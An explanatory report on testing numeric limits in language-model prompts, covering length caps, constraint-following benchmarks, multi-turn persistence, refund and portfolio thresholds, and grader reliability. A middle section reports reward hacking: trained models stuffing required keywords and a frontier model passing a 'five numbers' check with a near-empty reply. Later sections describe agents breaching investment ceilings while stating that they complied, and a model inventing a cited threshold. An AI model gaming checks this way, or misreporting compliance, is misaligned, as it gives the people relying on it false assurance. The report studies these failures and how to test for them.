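Mathematics answers can be checked against a correct answer, but most capped outputs need a judge, and an output's length can affect its score. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared answers to 50 questions generated under concise, neutral and verbose prompts, scoring each answer on how faithful it was to its source documents. Adjusting the scores statistically for length reversed the ranking, putting verbose answers first at 0.824 and concise ones last at 0.714.

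Which ranking to use depends on the question. The prompts caused the differences in length, so the adjusted scores estimate how concise answers would rate if they were as long as verbose ones, and no user will receive such answers. Someone choosing between the prompts needs the unadjusted scores, preferably with a check that the judge doesn't favour one length.

Counting factual claims helps show how much content a constraint removes. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) used GPT-4o to list 11 to 20 claims in each unconstrained answer and check which of them the constrained answer still conveyed. On average, the constrained answers conveyed 49.8% of the claims. Mistral-7B-Instruct's constrained answers kept 59.2% of the length and 53.9% of the claims, so the constraints had removed more than padding.

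This method gives every claim in the long answer equal weight. Before looking at any output, a tester who knows the subject can improve on it by listing the facts a good answer must contain. For the question about autumn leaves, the list might have four entries, and a 100-word answer that covers all four has lost nothing important.

### A length limit in Claude Code

Careful testing can miss a loss of quality. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands through software tools and writes short messages as it works. In April 2026, Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote more than its predecessor. The extra text helped on hard problems but used more tokens.

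Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two length limits that the company added to the system prompt. The first was "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words", and the second was "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail." Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the change with the new model on 16 April.

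Users were already complaining about Claude Code before that date. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in March, and a bug introduced later that month kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Because several faults affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, this time with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits on 20 April.

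A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose an agent solves 70% of tasks without the limits and 67% with them. If each version gets different tasks, each needs about 1,900 before the difference is twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for ruling out chance. If both versions get the same tasks and their results differ on only one in ten, about 440 tasks are enough. Even a large test won't show the drop if it contains the wrong kind of task. The drop appeared in only one of Anthropic's broader evaluations.

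Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also gives changes that might reduce the model's intelligence a longer trial and releases them gradually. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that by July Anthropic had cut over 80% of that prompt for its more advanced models.

The case is good evidence that a length instruction can harm work that isn't mainly about writing, but it doesn't show what caused the harm. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". It also introduced the two limits together, and only the 100-word limit had an exception. An agent can use messages between tool calls to note what it found and plan its next step, so the 25-word limit is a plausible cause, but Anthropic reports no separate test of it.

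Anthropic also does not report a comparison with an instruction such as "keep messages brief", so the drop could have come from the specific numbers or from asking for less text.

### Separating the number from the brevity

Asking for a brief answer can lower its quality even without a numeric limit. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based on false or satirical stories. System prompts such as "Answer the question briefly" significantly affected 11 of the models, lowering their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The researchers suggest that a brief answer leaves too little room for the explanation a model needs to reject a false premise.

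The loss of quality is often smaller. In *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025), the instruction "Please write as concisely as possible" lowered correctness by an average of 1.7 percentage points. *BenchOverflow* (2026) reports that a reminder to be concise turned some fully correct answers into partly correct ones, and that for several models it rarely led to non-answers.

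To isolate the effect of the number, a test has to compare answers of equal length. Lee and colleagues come close to this. Their word caps and "Be concise" fell on nearly the same curve of accuracy against length, which suggests that shortening the answer lowers accuracy and the form of the instruction hardly matters. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) reports evidence against this. GPT-4o-mini described images either as concisely as possible or within 200 characters, and at matched lengths the descriptions written under the numeric limit were less specific. The difference was small, explaining about 1% of the variation, and it comes from one older model given a character limit.

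A tester can repeat the comparison with a fourth version of each prompt that asks for a brief answer without giving a number. The tester then adjusts the tight cap until both versions produce answers of the same average length. If the capped answers still score lower, the number itself is lowering quality, rather than the shorter length. For an agent like Claude Code, the score should be the share of coding tasks it completes, since its messages could look good while the code gets worse.

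## Testing whether a limit carries over to other numbers and situations

A prompt that keeps answers to five bullet points in testing may stop working in use if the writer changes the five to eight, a user asks for a table, or the conversation runs to thirty messages. These changes raise three separate questions. If a model follows a limit with one number, does it follow the same limit with other numbers? If it follows one kind of limit, does it follow other kinds? And does a limit stated once still apply in later turns and in parts of the output that the writer didn't think of?

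The best evidence on the first two questions comes from experiments that train a model on some limits and test it on others.

### Unfamiliar constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether high IFEval scores reflect a general skill. IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint are public, and some developers generate training data from the same list. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of constraint, which the researchers wrote or collected from people who use language models. Many of the constraints contain a number, such as a range for the word count, an exact count of numerals, or a rule that each sentence must be a fixed number of words longer than the one before. The researchers attached most of the constraints to unpublished requests from real chatbot users, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request.

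Models that did well on IFEval scored far lower on IFBench. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B DPO, the open model used in most of the training experiments, scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because many of the new constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, are harder even for a person who has seen neither benchmark. To separate overfitting from difficulty, a test has to keep the constraint and change only the number. The researchers ran such a test as part of their training experiments.

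### Training on checked answers

Their training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which programs score the model's answers. It works in five steps.

1. The researchers take a request from a public training set and append up to five or six constraints, leaving out combinations that contradict each other.
2. The model writes 16 different answers to the prompt.
3. A checker tests each constraint. An answer's reward is the sum of the results, each multiplied by a weight.
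4. An algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the average for the 16 answers. It then adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. The process repeats with new prompts for about 2,000 steps, which took roughly a day on eight processors.

Training prompts take little work to produce because nobody has to write a sample answer for them. But the model learns nothing from a prompt when all 16 answers get the same reward, since none is better than the average.

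This training raised Tülu's score to 92.2% on IFEval and 44.6% on IFBench. On IFEval's length constraints it rose from 68.6% to 89.3%.

### From one range of numbers to another

Pyatkin and colleagues then varied the numbers in the training constraints. For "at most N sentences", the test used values of N from 1 to 20. They trained one version of the model on values from 20 to 40, another on the test range, and a third on a wider range that included the test values. They varied the other numeric constraints in the same way.

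The model trained on different numbers consistently scored lower on IFEval than the other two. The model trained on the wider range did about as well as the one trained on the test range, and often better.

The choice of training numbers affected the results, so the model hadn't fully learned the rule of finishing by sentence N. What it learned depended partly on the values it had seen. But the model trained on the wider range did no worse despite having less practice at the test values, which is evidence against the idea that models learn each value separately.

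Another possible explanation for the lower score on tight caps is that the model had hardly practised keeping to a cap. Many answers have fewer than 20 sentences anyway, so a cap between 20 and 40 often has no effect. All 16 answers then pass and the model learns nothing. Training on caps of 4, 8 and 12 sentences and testing on 6 and 10 would show whether the problem was lack of practice or a skill tied to the numbers 20 to 40, since all of those caps are tight.

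It is safest for prompt writers to test every number their application will use, though the risk that a limit won't carry over to a new number is probably smaller with stronger models. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed an IFEval prompt together with three variants of it 90.4% of the time when the variants only rephrased the prompt, and 88.7% of the time when they changed the constraint or the task. Those changes included new numbers, which therefore seem to have been only slightly harder for GPT-5 than new wording.

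### From one kind of limit to another

Pyatkin and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of constraint helps with another by removing one category at a time from the training data. Removing length constraints or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing constraints on letter case or format hardly changed it. Training on other constraints evidently doesn't replace training on length. The model was also weakest at length and keywords before training, so these categories had the most room to improve.

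Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with fewer, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

### The cost to the answer

A model can learn to pass the checker while neglecting the request. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a flower shop that wants to know which price cut would maximise its profit. The response also had to contain at least 972 words, four keywords, five uses of the word "interview" and six highlighted sections. The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold.

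The table shows the effect on Tülu's scores. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge general answers. The last column shows the scores when Tülu is also rewarded for answers that a separate model, called a preference model, rates highly for general quality.

| Test | Before training | Checkers only | Checkers and preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
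| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Adding the preference model restored most of the lost quality but removed most of the gain on IFBench. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points with checkers alone.

Frontier models show the same problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation containing exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Judges rated this answer 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer without the constraint. Among the frontier models in the study, those with higher IFBench scores tended to write worse answers.

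Yoon and colleagues also repeated the training on five small model configurations. Average compliance rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Difficult constraints make any answer worse, so some loss is unavoidable. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed the checker both before and after training, so the model could have satisfied those constraints without losing that much quality.

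Their remedy, CALIF, uses a copy of the model from before training. The copy answers the request once with the constraints and once without them, and the software calculates how probable each answer would be as a reply to the request alone. During training, an answer that satisfies at least one constraint earns a bonus if its probability lies between those two values. An answer above the upper value earns no bonus, because rewarding probability without a ceiling had produced long, repetitive text. With CALIF, average compliance rose to 34.6%, less than half the earlier gain, but quality stayed at 4.59.

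In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the loss by using programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to judge qualities such as style. An early version of Tülu improved from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2. It had more room to improve on AlpacaEval than Pyatkin and colleagues' model, which started at 33.5. A second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, also gained on IFEval and lost only about a point on AlpacaEval.

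The order of training may matter too. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that constraint training led models to begin mathematics answers with the result instead of the working. The models then solved fewer problems, even with 32 attempts at each, which gave later mathematics training a weaker starting point. Each configuration ran only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

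### Later turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep following constraints through 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. The constraints came from real chats, and limits on numbers were one of four categories. A reply counted as correct only if it met every constraint in force. IFBench also has a multi-turn version, but it doesn't test whether a limit persists because it gives the constraint in the last message.

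| How the constraints arrive | Average drop from turn 1 to turn 50, 11 models | Drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | 12% or less |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more later | 63% | 40% |

The last row exaggerates the effect of time, because the model has one constraint to meet at turn 1 and three at turn 50. When the researchers replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level even late in the conversation, so a long history doesn't prevent a model from following a new instruction. Accuracy then fell faster than it had before the replacement.

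A language model judged the replies. It was right about 94% of the time on test cases, but Peng and colleagues found that such judges are especially bad at checking length and keywords. The drops are therefore better evidence about constraints in general than about word limits.

*Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example in which models were asked for three bullet points and 100 to 130 words in every turn. GPT-4.1 stayed within the word range, while Llama-3.1-8B exceeded it in turns 2 and 3 and returned to it after a reminder in turn 4.

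As a conversation gets longer, models seem to become less reliable at obeying prohibitions than at meeting requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included a required incident number every time. Perhaps the incident numbers in earlier replies serve as reminders of the requirement, while nothing in a reply without bullets points to the ban. A cap is also a prohibition, so models may obey it less often as the conversation continues, though the study's example doesn't involve a numeric limit.

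Models can restate their constraints accurately while breaking them, so asking a model whether it remembers the limit isn't an adequate test. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) measures this as "knows-but-violates".

A model can also keep following a limit after the user withdraws it. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) wrote conversations of four to eight turns in which the user adds, changes and withdraws constraints, including word caps. Llama-3.1-8B met 89% of the active constraints in the first turn and 65% in the eighth. It also kept obeying about 11% of the withdrawn constraints, excluding those that an ordinary reply would often satisfy by chance.

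Varshney and Yadav then gave the model an accurate list of the constraints at every turn. Without the list, the model had met 80% of the active constraints in the same set of conversations and obeyed 13% of the withdrawn ones. With a list of only the active constraints, it met 88% of them and obeyed about 15% of the withdrawn ones. When the list also included the withdrawn constraints, under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, the model obeyed 38% of the withdrawn ones. An application that repeats its limits should therefore list only the current ones.

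Training on single prompts can raise a model's accuracy without much reducing how far it falls over later turns. Peng and colleagues' method raised Tülu's accuracy from 67.3% to 79.4% in the first turn of a three-turn test, and from 40.3% to 54.0% in the third. The model improved throughout, but the drop from the first turn to the third only shrank from 27 points to 25.

### Many instructions at once

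A limit also has to work alongside the rest of the prompt. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints at a time and checked them all by program. With *k* constraints in the prompt, the average pass rate for each one closely followed this formula:

pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added constraint lowers the compliance rate to 92.2% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models followed each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. Even a model that followed each one 90% of the time would follow all eight only 43% of the time if its failures were independent.

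The best model, GPT-5.5, had less than a 50% chance of meeting every constraint once it was given seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Compliance fell about twice as fast for limits on structure, such as sentence and paragraph counts, as for limits on vocabulary. Telling models to plan first made no consistent difference.

These thresholds don't apply directly to ordinary prompts, because Vasileva's constraints include hidden messages and banned letters. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more typical requirements, up to 20 of them, for marketing emails, memos and similar texts. All seven models kept sentences to 25 words in over 99% of answers, but results for other limits depended on the model. Qwen3 8B kept the body to two or three paragraphs 99% of the time but wrote paragraphs of two to four sentences only 62%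 of the time. Mixtral met the first of these limits 57% of the time and the second 91%.

An answer passed a requirement if it earned at least half marks, so a few long sentences might not have counted as a failure. Compliance still fell for nearly all models when they were given more than 15 requirements. Some models followed the early items in the list more reliably and others the later ones, so moving an important limit to the top won't always help.

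### A test grid for "at most five bullet points"

The test starts with 50 requests that produce about ten bullet points each without a limit. The tester adds "Use at most five bullet points" and then changes one thing at a time.

| Change | What to try | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| None | the limit as written | bullets |
| Number | at most 3, 4, 8 and 12 | bullets, against the new limit |
| Nesting | requests whose topics have natural subtopics | top-level bullets and all bullets |
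| Format | a numbered list; a table | numbered items; table rows |
| Several lists | "give the pros and cons" | bullets in each list and in total |
| Later turns | the limit in the first message only | bullets at turns 2, 5, 10 and 20 |
| New limit | "up to eight is fine now" at turn 5 | whether lists stay at five |
| Other instructions | four more, then nine more | bullets, and whether the rest hold |

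That makes 16 conditions, or 800 scored answers. Testing every combination would take many thousands of answers, but it's worth adding one or two combinations that users are likely to produce, such as a nested list at turn 10.

The checker has to count nested bullets separately:

```
def count_bullets(text):
    marks = ("- ", "* ", "• ")
    lines = text.splitlines()
    top = sum(l.startswith(marks) for l in lines)
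    total = sum(l.lstrip().startswith(marks) for l in lines)
    return top, total
```

Suppose 97% of the nested answers have at most five top-level bullets, but only 55% have at most five bullets in total. The model can count to five but has applied the limit only to the top level. If the writer meant the total, the instruction should read "at most five bullet points, including sub-points".

A table with 12 rows contains no bullets, so this checker passes it. If the limit is meant to keep replies short, the table should fail, and "at most five items, in any format" would be a better instruction. If the limit exists because the application can't display long bulleted lists, the table may be fine.

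The cap of 12 is a loose one, which shows whether the lists grow towards the number.

The later turns need a control, because requests at turn 10 may be harder than those at turn 1. In a second set of conversations, the tester first states the limit at turn 10. If the model follows the limit at turn 10 in these conversations but breaks it at turn 10 when it was stated at turn 1, the limit's effect has weakened over the conversation and repeating it should help. If the model breaks it in both cases, a reminder probably won't be enough.

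## Testing numeric thresholds that govern decisions and actions

To apply a limit to a refund, a purchase or a budget, a model has to collect figures from several places, and one wrong figure can lead to a wrong payment. Unlike a length limit, this kind of limit doesn't require the model to track the length of a text it is still writing. Applying the instruction "Refund up to $200 without approval" takes five steps.

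1. Find the right quantity. If a customer with a $260 order wants a refund for one broken lamp that cost $60, the amount to check is $60.
2. Put it in the unit of the limit. A payment system that works in cents may show the lamp's price as 6000.
3. Add whatever already counts towards the limit, such as last week's refund.
4. Compare the total with the limit.
5. Act on the result, either by paying or by asking for approval and paying nothing yet.

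A correct decision doesn't prove that the model got all five steps right. If it overlooks an earlier refund of $20, it will still be right to pay for the lamp, because the total is far below $200 with or without that refund. Such errors change the outcome mainly near the limit, so people who test ordinary software place many cases on the limit and just to either side of it.

### Boundary cases for a $200 refund

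*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to customer-service agents, models that act through software tools. The paper defines a boundary as a division of users' requests into two groups that the agent must handle differently. A test needs cases from both groups, because an agent that approves everything will pass every case in one group.

The same request can also be within a limit at one time and over it at another. In one of their examples, a bank lets its agent raise a card's daily cash limit only once in 24 hours, so a first request is acceptable but an identical one an hour later is not.

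The refund instruction does not specify its scope, so the test below uses the original wording for some cases and "up to $200 per customer in total" for others.

| Case | Wording | Right decision | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $199.99 | original | pay | comparison |
| $200.00 | original | pay | comparison, at the limit |
| $200.01 | original | ask for approval | comparison |
| $150, then $80, same customer | original | depends on what the writer meant | reading of scope |
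| $150, then $80, same customer | per customer | pay $150, ask about $80 | adding up |
| $150, then $50, same customer | per customer | pay both | adding up, at the limit |
| $150 and $80, different customers | per customer | pay both | whose refunds to add |
| €190, at $1.10 per euro | original | ask for approval ($209) | conversion |
| ¥20,000, at 150 yen per dollar | original | pay ($133.33) | conversion |

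The first three cases each involve one refund in dollars, so a wrong decision suggests an error in comparing the amount with the limit. A model that stops at $200.00 but handles the other two correctly has probably read "up to $200" as "under $200".

The tester learns more from the $150 and $80 refunds by running them with both wordings. If the model pays both under the original wording but stops at the second under the explicit one, it can add but had taken the limit to apply to each refund, which the writer can fix by stating the scope. If it pays both under the explicit wording too, it probably either didn't find the first refund or didn't add it to the second. Putting "already refunded: $150" in the prompt shows which, since a model that then stops at the $80 refund had only failed to look up the earlier payment.

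A model that compares the numbers without converting them will get both currency cases wrong, because 190 is below 200 and 20,000 is above it. The tester has to supply the exchange rate, or the model may use an outdated one from its training data.

The order of the cases also matters. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang et al., 2026) found that correctly approving one case can make a model more likely to approve a later one that exceeds the limit. The $200.01 case should therefore be tested both in a new conversation and after several approved refunds.

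The program that scores the test can also make boundary errors. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System*, a 2026 paper on auditing hiring software, warns that computers store many decimals inexactly. A value of 0.05 can become 0.050000000000000044 and fail a check for "at most 0.05". The paper recommends rounding before comparing. For money, counting in whole cents is simpler.

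#### What automatically written tests find

Lin and colleagues had a model write boundary tests for agents that serve airline, shop, telephone and banking customers in the τ³-bench benchmark. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Of about 970 valid tests, only 12 exposed a fault that a human expert confirmed, and nine of those were in the shop area.

This failure rate is low, but the tests covered every kind of policy condition, and only some of those conditions were numeric limits. At least some tests were also easier than real use. In one, the user asks whether two flights in a reservation may have different cabin classes but doesn't ask the agent to make the change. An agent can describe a rule correctly and still break it when it has to look up the figures and act.

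The researchers also changed one passage of the policy at a time to check whether their tests would detect the agent's new behaviour. The tests detected all eight changes for the airline but only four of eight for the shop, although the shop had 276 tests. A generated test suite can therefore miss a changed rule, so anyone who depends on a particular limit should write tests for its boundary cases by hand.

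*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes measuring "boundary coverage", the share of a tool's limits for which at least one test run used a value at or near the limit. It takes those limits from the smallest and largest values the tool's settings can have, so if a refund tool accepts any amount and the $200 limit appears only in the prompt, the tester has to add that limit to the list.

### Errors in comparing and adding

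Comparing two numbers is usually the easiest of the five steps. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, report that models were always right when both numbers used the same notation. When one was in scientific notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time and made more mistakes when the numbers were close. Seven small open models were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and two of them almost always chose the second number. Linear probes could recover the right answer from those models' activations more than 93% of the time, much as they could recover correct counts from models that miscounted.

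GPT-4.1 is an old model that doesn't reason before it answers, and refund policies rarely use scientific notation. But a prompt may well combine "$200", "two hundred dollars" and "20000 cents", so the finding is a good reason to write all amounts the same way.

Using one notation doesn't always prevent errors. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, was always wrong in its normal chat format but always right when the question followed a plain "Q:". *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this kind of error to tokenization, because 9.11 often splits into "9", "." and "11", and 11 is larger than the 9 at the end of 9.9. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation if the same digits give a right answer in one format and a wrong one in another. Writing money with two decimal places, as in $9.80 and $9.11, makes the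 parts after the point equally long. This is a simple precaution, though neither paper tested it.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) traces a large share of models' addition mistakes to misaligned digits and to carrying errors, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Refunds of $149.95 and $50.05 make a good test of carrying, because their columns add up to 10, 9, 9 and 9 from right to left before any carrying, and the total is exactly $200.00. A strong current model will probably get this right, so the case is most useful for small models that answer without reasoning.

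### A 15% ceiling on each holding

Models had far more trouble with the running total in a test with simulated investments. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade cryptocurrencies and US shares at live prices for 30 days. Each account started with $10,000, and the models made decisions every four hours. One of the hard rules limited any single holding to 15% of the account. GPT-5.4 broke this rule 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max 36 times.

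Suppose a portfolio is worth $100,000, including $13,000 of one share, and a model is about to buy another $3,000 of that share with cash from the portfolio. The total stays at $100,000, so the holding would rise to $16,000, or 16%, and break the 15% limit. The most the model can buy is $2,000. A model that checks only the order (3%) or only the existing holding (13%) will approve the full $3,000 purchase.

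GPT-5.4 made this kind of error on 5 May 2026. It held 13.66% of its account in the cryptocurrency Solana and wrote that a $600 order would keep the holding below 15%. The account was worth a little over $10,000, so the order added almost 6 percentage points, and the checker recorded 19.44%. Any order above about $140 would have taken the holding past 15%. A $900 order two hours later took it to 28.04%.

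Qwen3-Max used the 15% maximum as a target, as models often do with word caps. It put exactly 15% of its account into Ether, another cryptocurrency, which left no margin when a price rise of about 5% took the holding to 15.69%. The model explained the cause correctly, sold enough to return to exactly 15%, and then placed two orders for Solana, each for 15% of the account. The checker counted the second order as a breach at 27.74%, although the trading record shows no such purchase.

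In the $100,000 portfolio, a holding that must stay within 15% even after its price rises by 10% can start at no more than about 13.8%. The model could then buy only about $800 more, instead of $2,000. A writer who wants this margin has to ask for it, and should also say whether the ceiling applies only when the model buys or at all times, since a price rise can push a holding over the ceiling even if the model buys nothing.

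The instructions may have encouraged some of the breaches. They described profit as the model's "primary mission", and a lower-priority preference discouraged trades smaller than 10% of the account. A model that already has more than 5% in one asset can't buy another 10% and stay within the 15% ceiling. The breaches were still errors, because the ceiling clearly took priority in the prompt, but the results are a poor guide to how often models would break the ceiling without competing instructions.

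#### Breaches that did not happen

On 19 April, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that Ether and Solana had reached 15.10% and 15.43% of its account. It sold about $159 of the two and bought Bitcoin. The checker found that no holding had exceeded the ceiling. On 1 May, the same model correctly reported that Ether was at 15.06% and sold $60 of it to bring the holding down to 14.47%. Both reports cited the rule and gave exact percentages, so a reader could not have told from the wording which breach was real.

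A test that counts only breaches would have missed the first error, because the unnecessary trades stayed within the rules. A shop's assistant would make an equivalent error if it refused a $150 refund because it treated the customer as having already received $100.

#### Out-of-date totals and the cost of the next step

A model can also add correctly to an out-of-date total. In another part of the trading test, the simulator was slow to update the holdings after a purchase. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked its account, didn't see the new position and bought again several times. Zhao and colleagues discarded that run because the fault lay in the simulator, but a refund system can have the same delay. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a customer-service task in which the first refund comes back as "processing", and the agent can look up whether it later succeeded. The writer of a $200 limit should decide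 whether a pending refund counts towards it.

Agents working within a budget must check before each step that enough remains to complete it. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 21 of 60 runs used up their token budget, although the agents had tools to track it and a warning that the software would stop them. Eight of those runs ended without the required output. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should watch its budget, then started a script to label thousands of samples one call at a time, and the budget soon ran out.

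*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that five frontier agents were consistently too optimistic about their budgets and kept using them on tasks they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents weren't reliably better at judging this (correlation about 0.35). A useful test gives the agent a nearly exhausted budget and a next step that requires more than what remains.

### The right number and the wrong limit

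A model can measure and add correctly but compare the result with a limit that doesn't apply. Messi, Pärn and colleagues (2026) describe such errors in *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems*, where an assistant answers questions about indoor air. The sensors measured 17.2 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, and the model said this was above the US Environmental Protection Agency's daily standard, which is 35. The reading did exceed the World Health Organization's guideline of 15.

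The model correctly identified that the reading exceeded a limit, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether the reading was too high. The mistake would matter if every breach of the EPA standard had to be reported.

In other answers, the model got more than the source wrong.

| What the model said | What was true |
|---|---|
| chemical vapours at 0.64 parts per million (ppm), below a limit of 0.8 | the reading was 1.25 and the limit 0.102 |
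| an air-quality score of 0 fits low pollution | 0 is the worst score on the scale |
| a vapour reading of 0.08 ppm exceeds the limit of 0.061, then in the next turn the same reading is acceptable | the software had supplied the limit for only one of the two answers |

When the developers told the model to cite the source of every limit, it invented a threshold of 0.07 ppm and attributed it to a real standard. An instruction to cite sources doesn't help much if the right limit isn't in the prompt. Messi and colleagues noted these examples during development, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur. The errors were serious enough that the team moved the comparison into ordinary code.

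The finished system compares a reading only with a limit in the same unit. If it has no such limit, it reports the reading as unrated. A prompt can include the same rule, as in "If you have no limit in the same unit, say so and don't judge the reading."

A test should also include a limit that differs from the usual one. In the *AGIBenchmark* task, the shop's return window is 45 days, not 30, which makes one more item refundable. An agent that assumes the usual 30 days would wrongly refuse to refund that item. The tester can also lower the $200 limit to $170 and see whether the model still pays $185.

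### Whether graders agree that the model followed the policy

Finally, the tester has to decide whether each outcome was right, which means checking more than the payment. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which the agent may offer a small credit but needs the finance department's approval for a larger refund. The customer demands far more than the limit, and no approval exists. An agent that pays nothing can still fail by promising the refund or by claiming that it has passed the request to finance.

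Judging such conversations against a whole policy is difficult even for people. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a colleague independently labelled 120 airline and shop conversations from tau2-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Lin, Yu and colleagues used. They agreed 65% of the time on whether the agent had followed the policy. After they met to settle their criteria and judged the conversations again, agreement rose to 74%, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.31.

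Automatic graders did no better on this question. Im compared four of them with the final human labels, and none was more accurate than a rule that calls every conversation compliant, which would be right about 69% of the time. A language-model judge asked whether a conversation had succeeded overall gave the same verdict twice 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2% of 2,160 conversations, so a judge's consistency is poor evidence that it is right.

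In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed a customer's data against the policy. Judges based on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version missed 9 to 11 of these, depending on the set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 6, but caught all 11 when the policy document was in its prompt. With the document, however, it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations that the human graders considered fully correct.

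Most of these policies involve more than numbers, and graders should agree more often about a refund limit once its scope is in writing. A program can compare the amount in the payment record with the expected decision, but it has to check the amount, not just whether a refund was made. Im's simplest grader looked only at whether a change should have happened and whether one did. It caught all 11 forbidden changes but missed 25 conversations in which the agent was right to make a change and got its content or timing wrong. It would also pass an agent that refunded $230 instead of the correct $130.

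An agent can pay the correct amount and still break a rule. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and others, who found that 8 to 17% of data-changing actions in the airline tasks violated the policy although the final records were correct. In the refund test, an agent might pay a customer $80 without checking for earlier refunds. If the customer happened to have had none, the amount would be correct, but the tool log would show no check.

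## Choosing between a number and a general standard

Graders can agree more easily on whether an agent kept to a $200 refund limit than on whether its refunds were reasonable. But the same limit stops the agent from refunding $205 to a customer whose lamp arrived in pieces, even though the shop's owner would have approved it. Lawyers have long argued over when a clear limit is worth such bad results. Most of their arguments also apply to language models, although some of the drawbacks are different.

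### Rules and standards in legal theory

Kaplow treats the choice mainly as a matter of cost. A rule usually costs more to create than a standard, because lawmakers have to work out its content in advance. But a standard usually costs more to use, because people must predict what it requires before they act, and a court must decide afterwards whether they met it. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour studies roads and accidents once. If it requires only a reasonable speed, every driver and every judge has to repeat part of that work.

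The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends on how many similar cases will arise. A detailed rule is worth writing when thousands of cases share the features that matter, because the work is done once and benefits them all. When cases are rare and differ widely, most of that work is wasted. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

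Rules also give wrong results in some cases because, as Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains, every rule rests on a generalisation. A restaurant manager who wants a quiet dining room may ban dogs because dogs often disturb people. The ban is over-inclusive, since it keeps out a well-trained guide dog, and under-inclusive, since it lets in a noisy child. If the manager admitted any dog that seemed quiet, the real instruction would be "no disturbances", and it would no longer matter whether the visitor was a dog. On Schauer's account, following a rule means applying it even where it fails to serve its purpose.

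A 100-word cap rules out a 130-word answer that contains a necessary warning, but allows a 98-word answer to a question that needs only ten words.

A rule can be simple or detailed, so Kaplow separates this problem from the choice between rules and standards. "Up to $200, or up to $400 if the item arrived broken" is still a rule, but it gives the wrong result less often than "up to $200". Judges can also apply a standard crudely. It's therefore unfair to compare the simplest number with the most thoughtful judgement.

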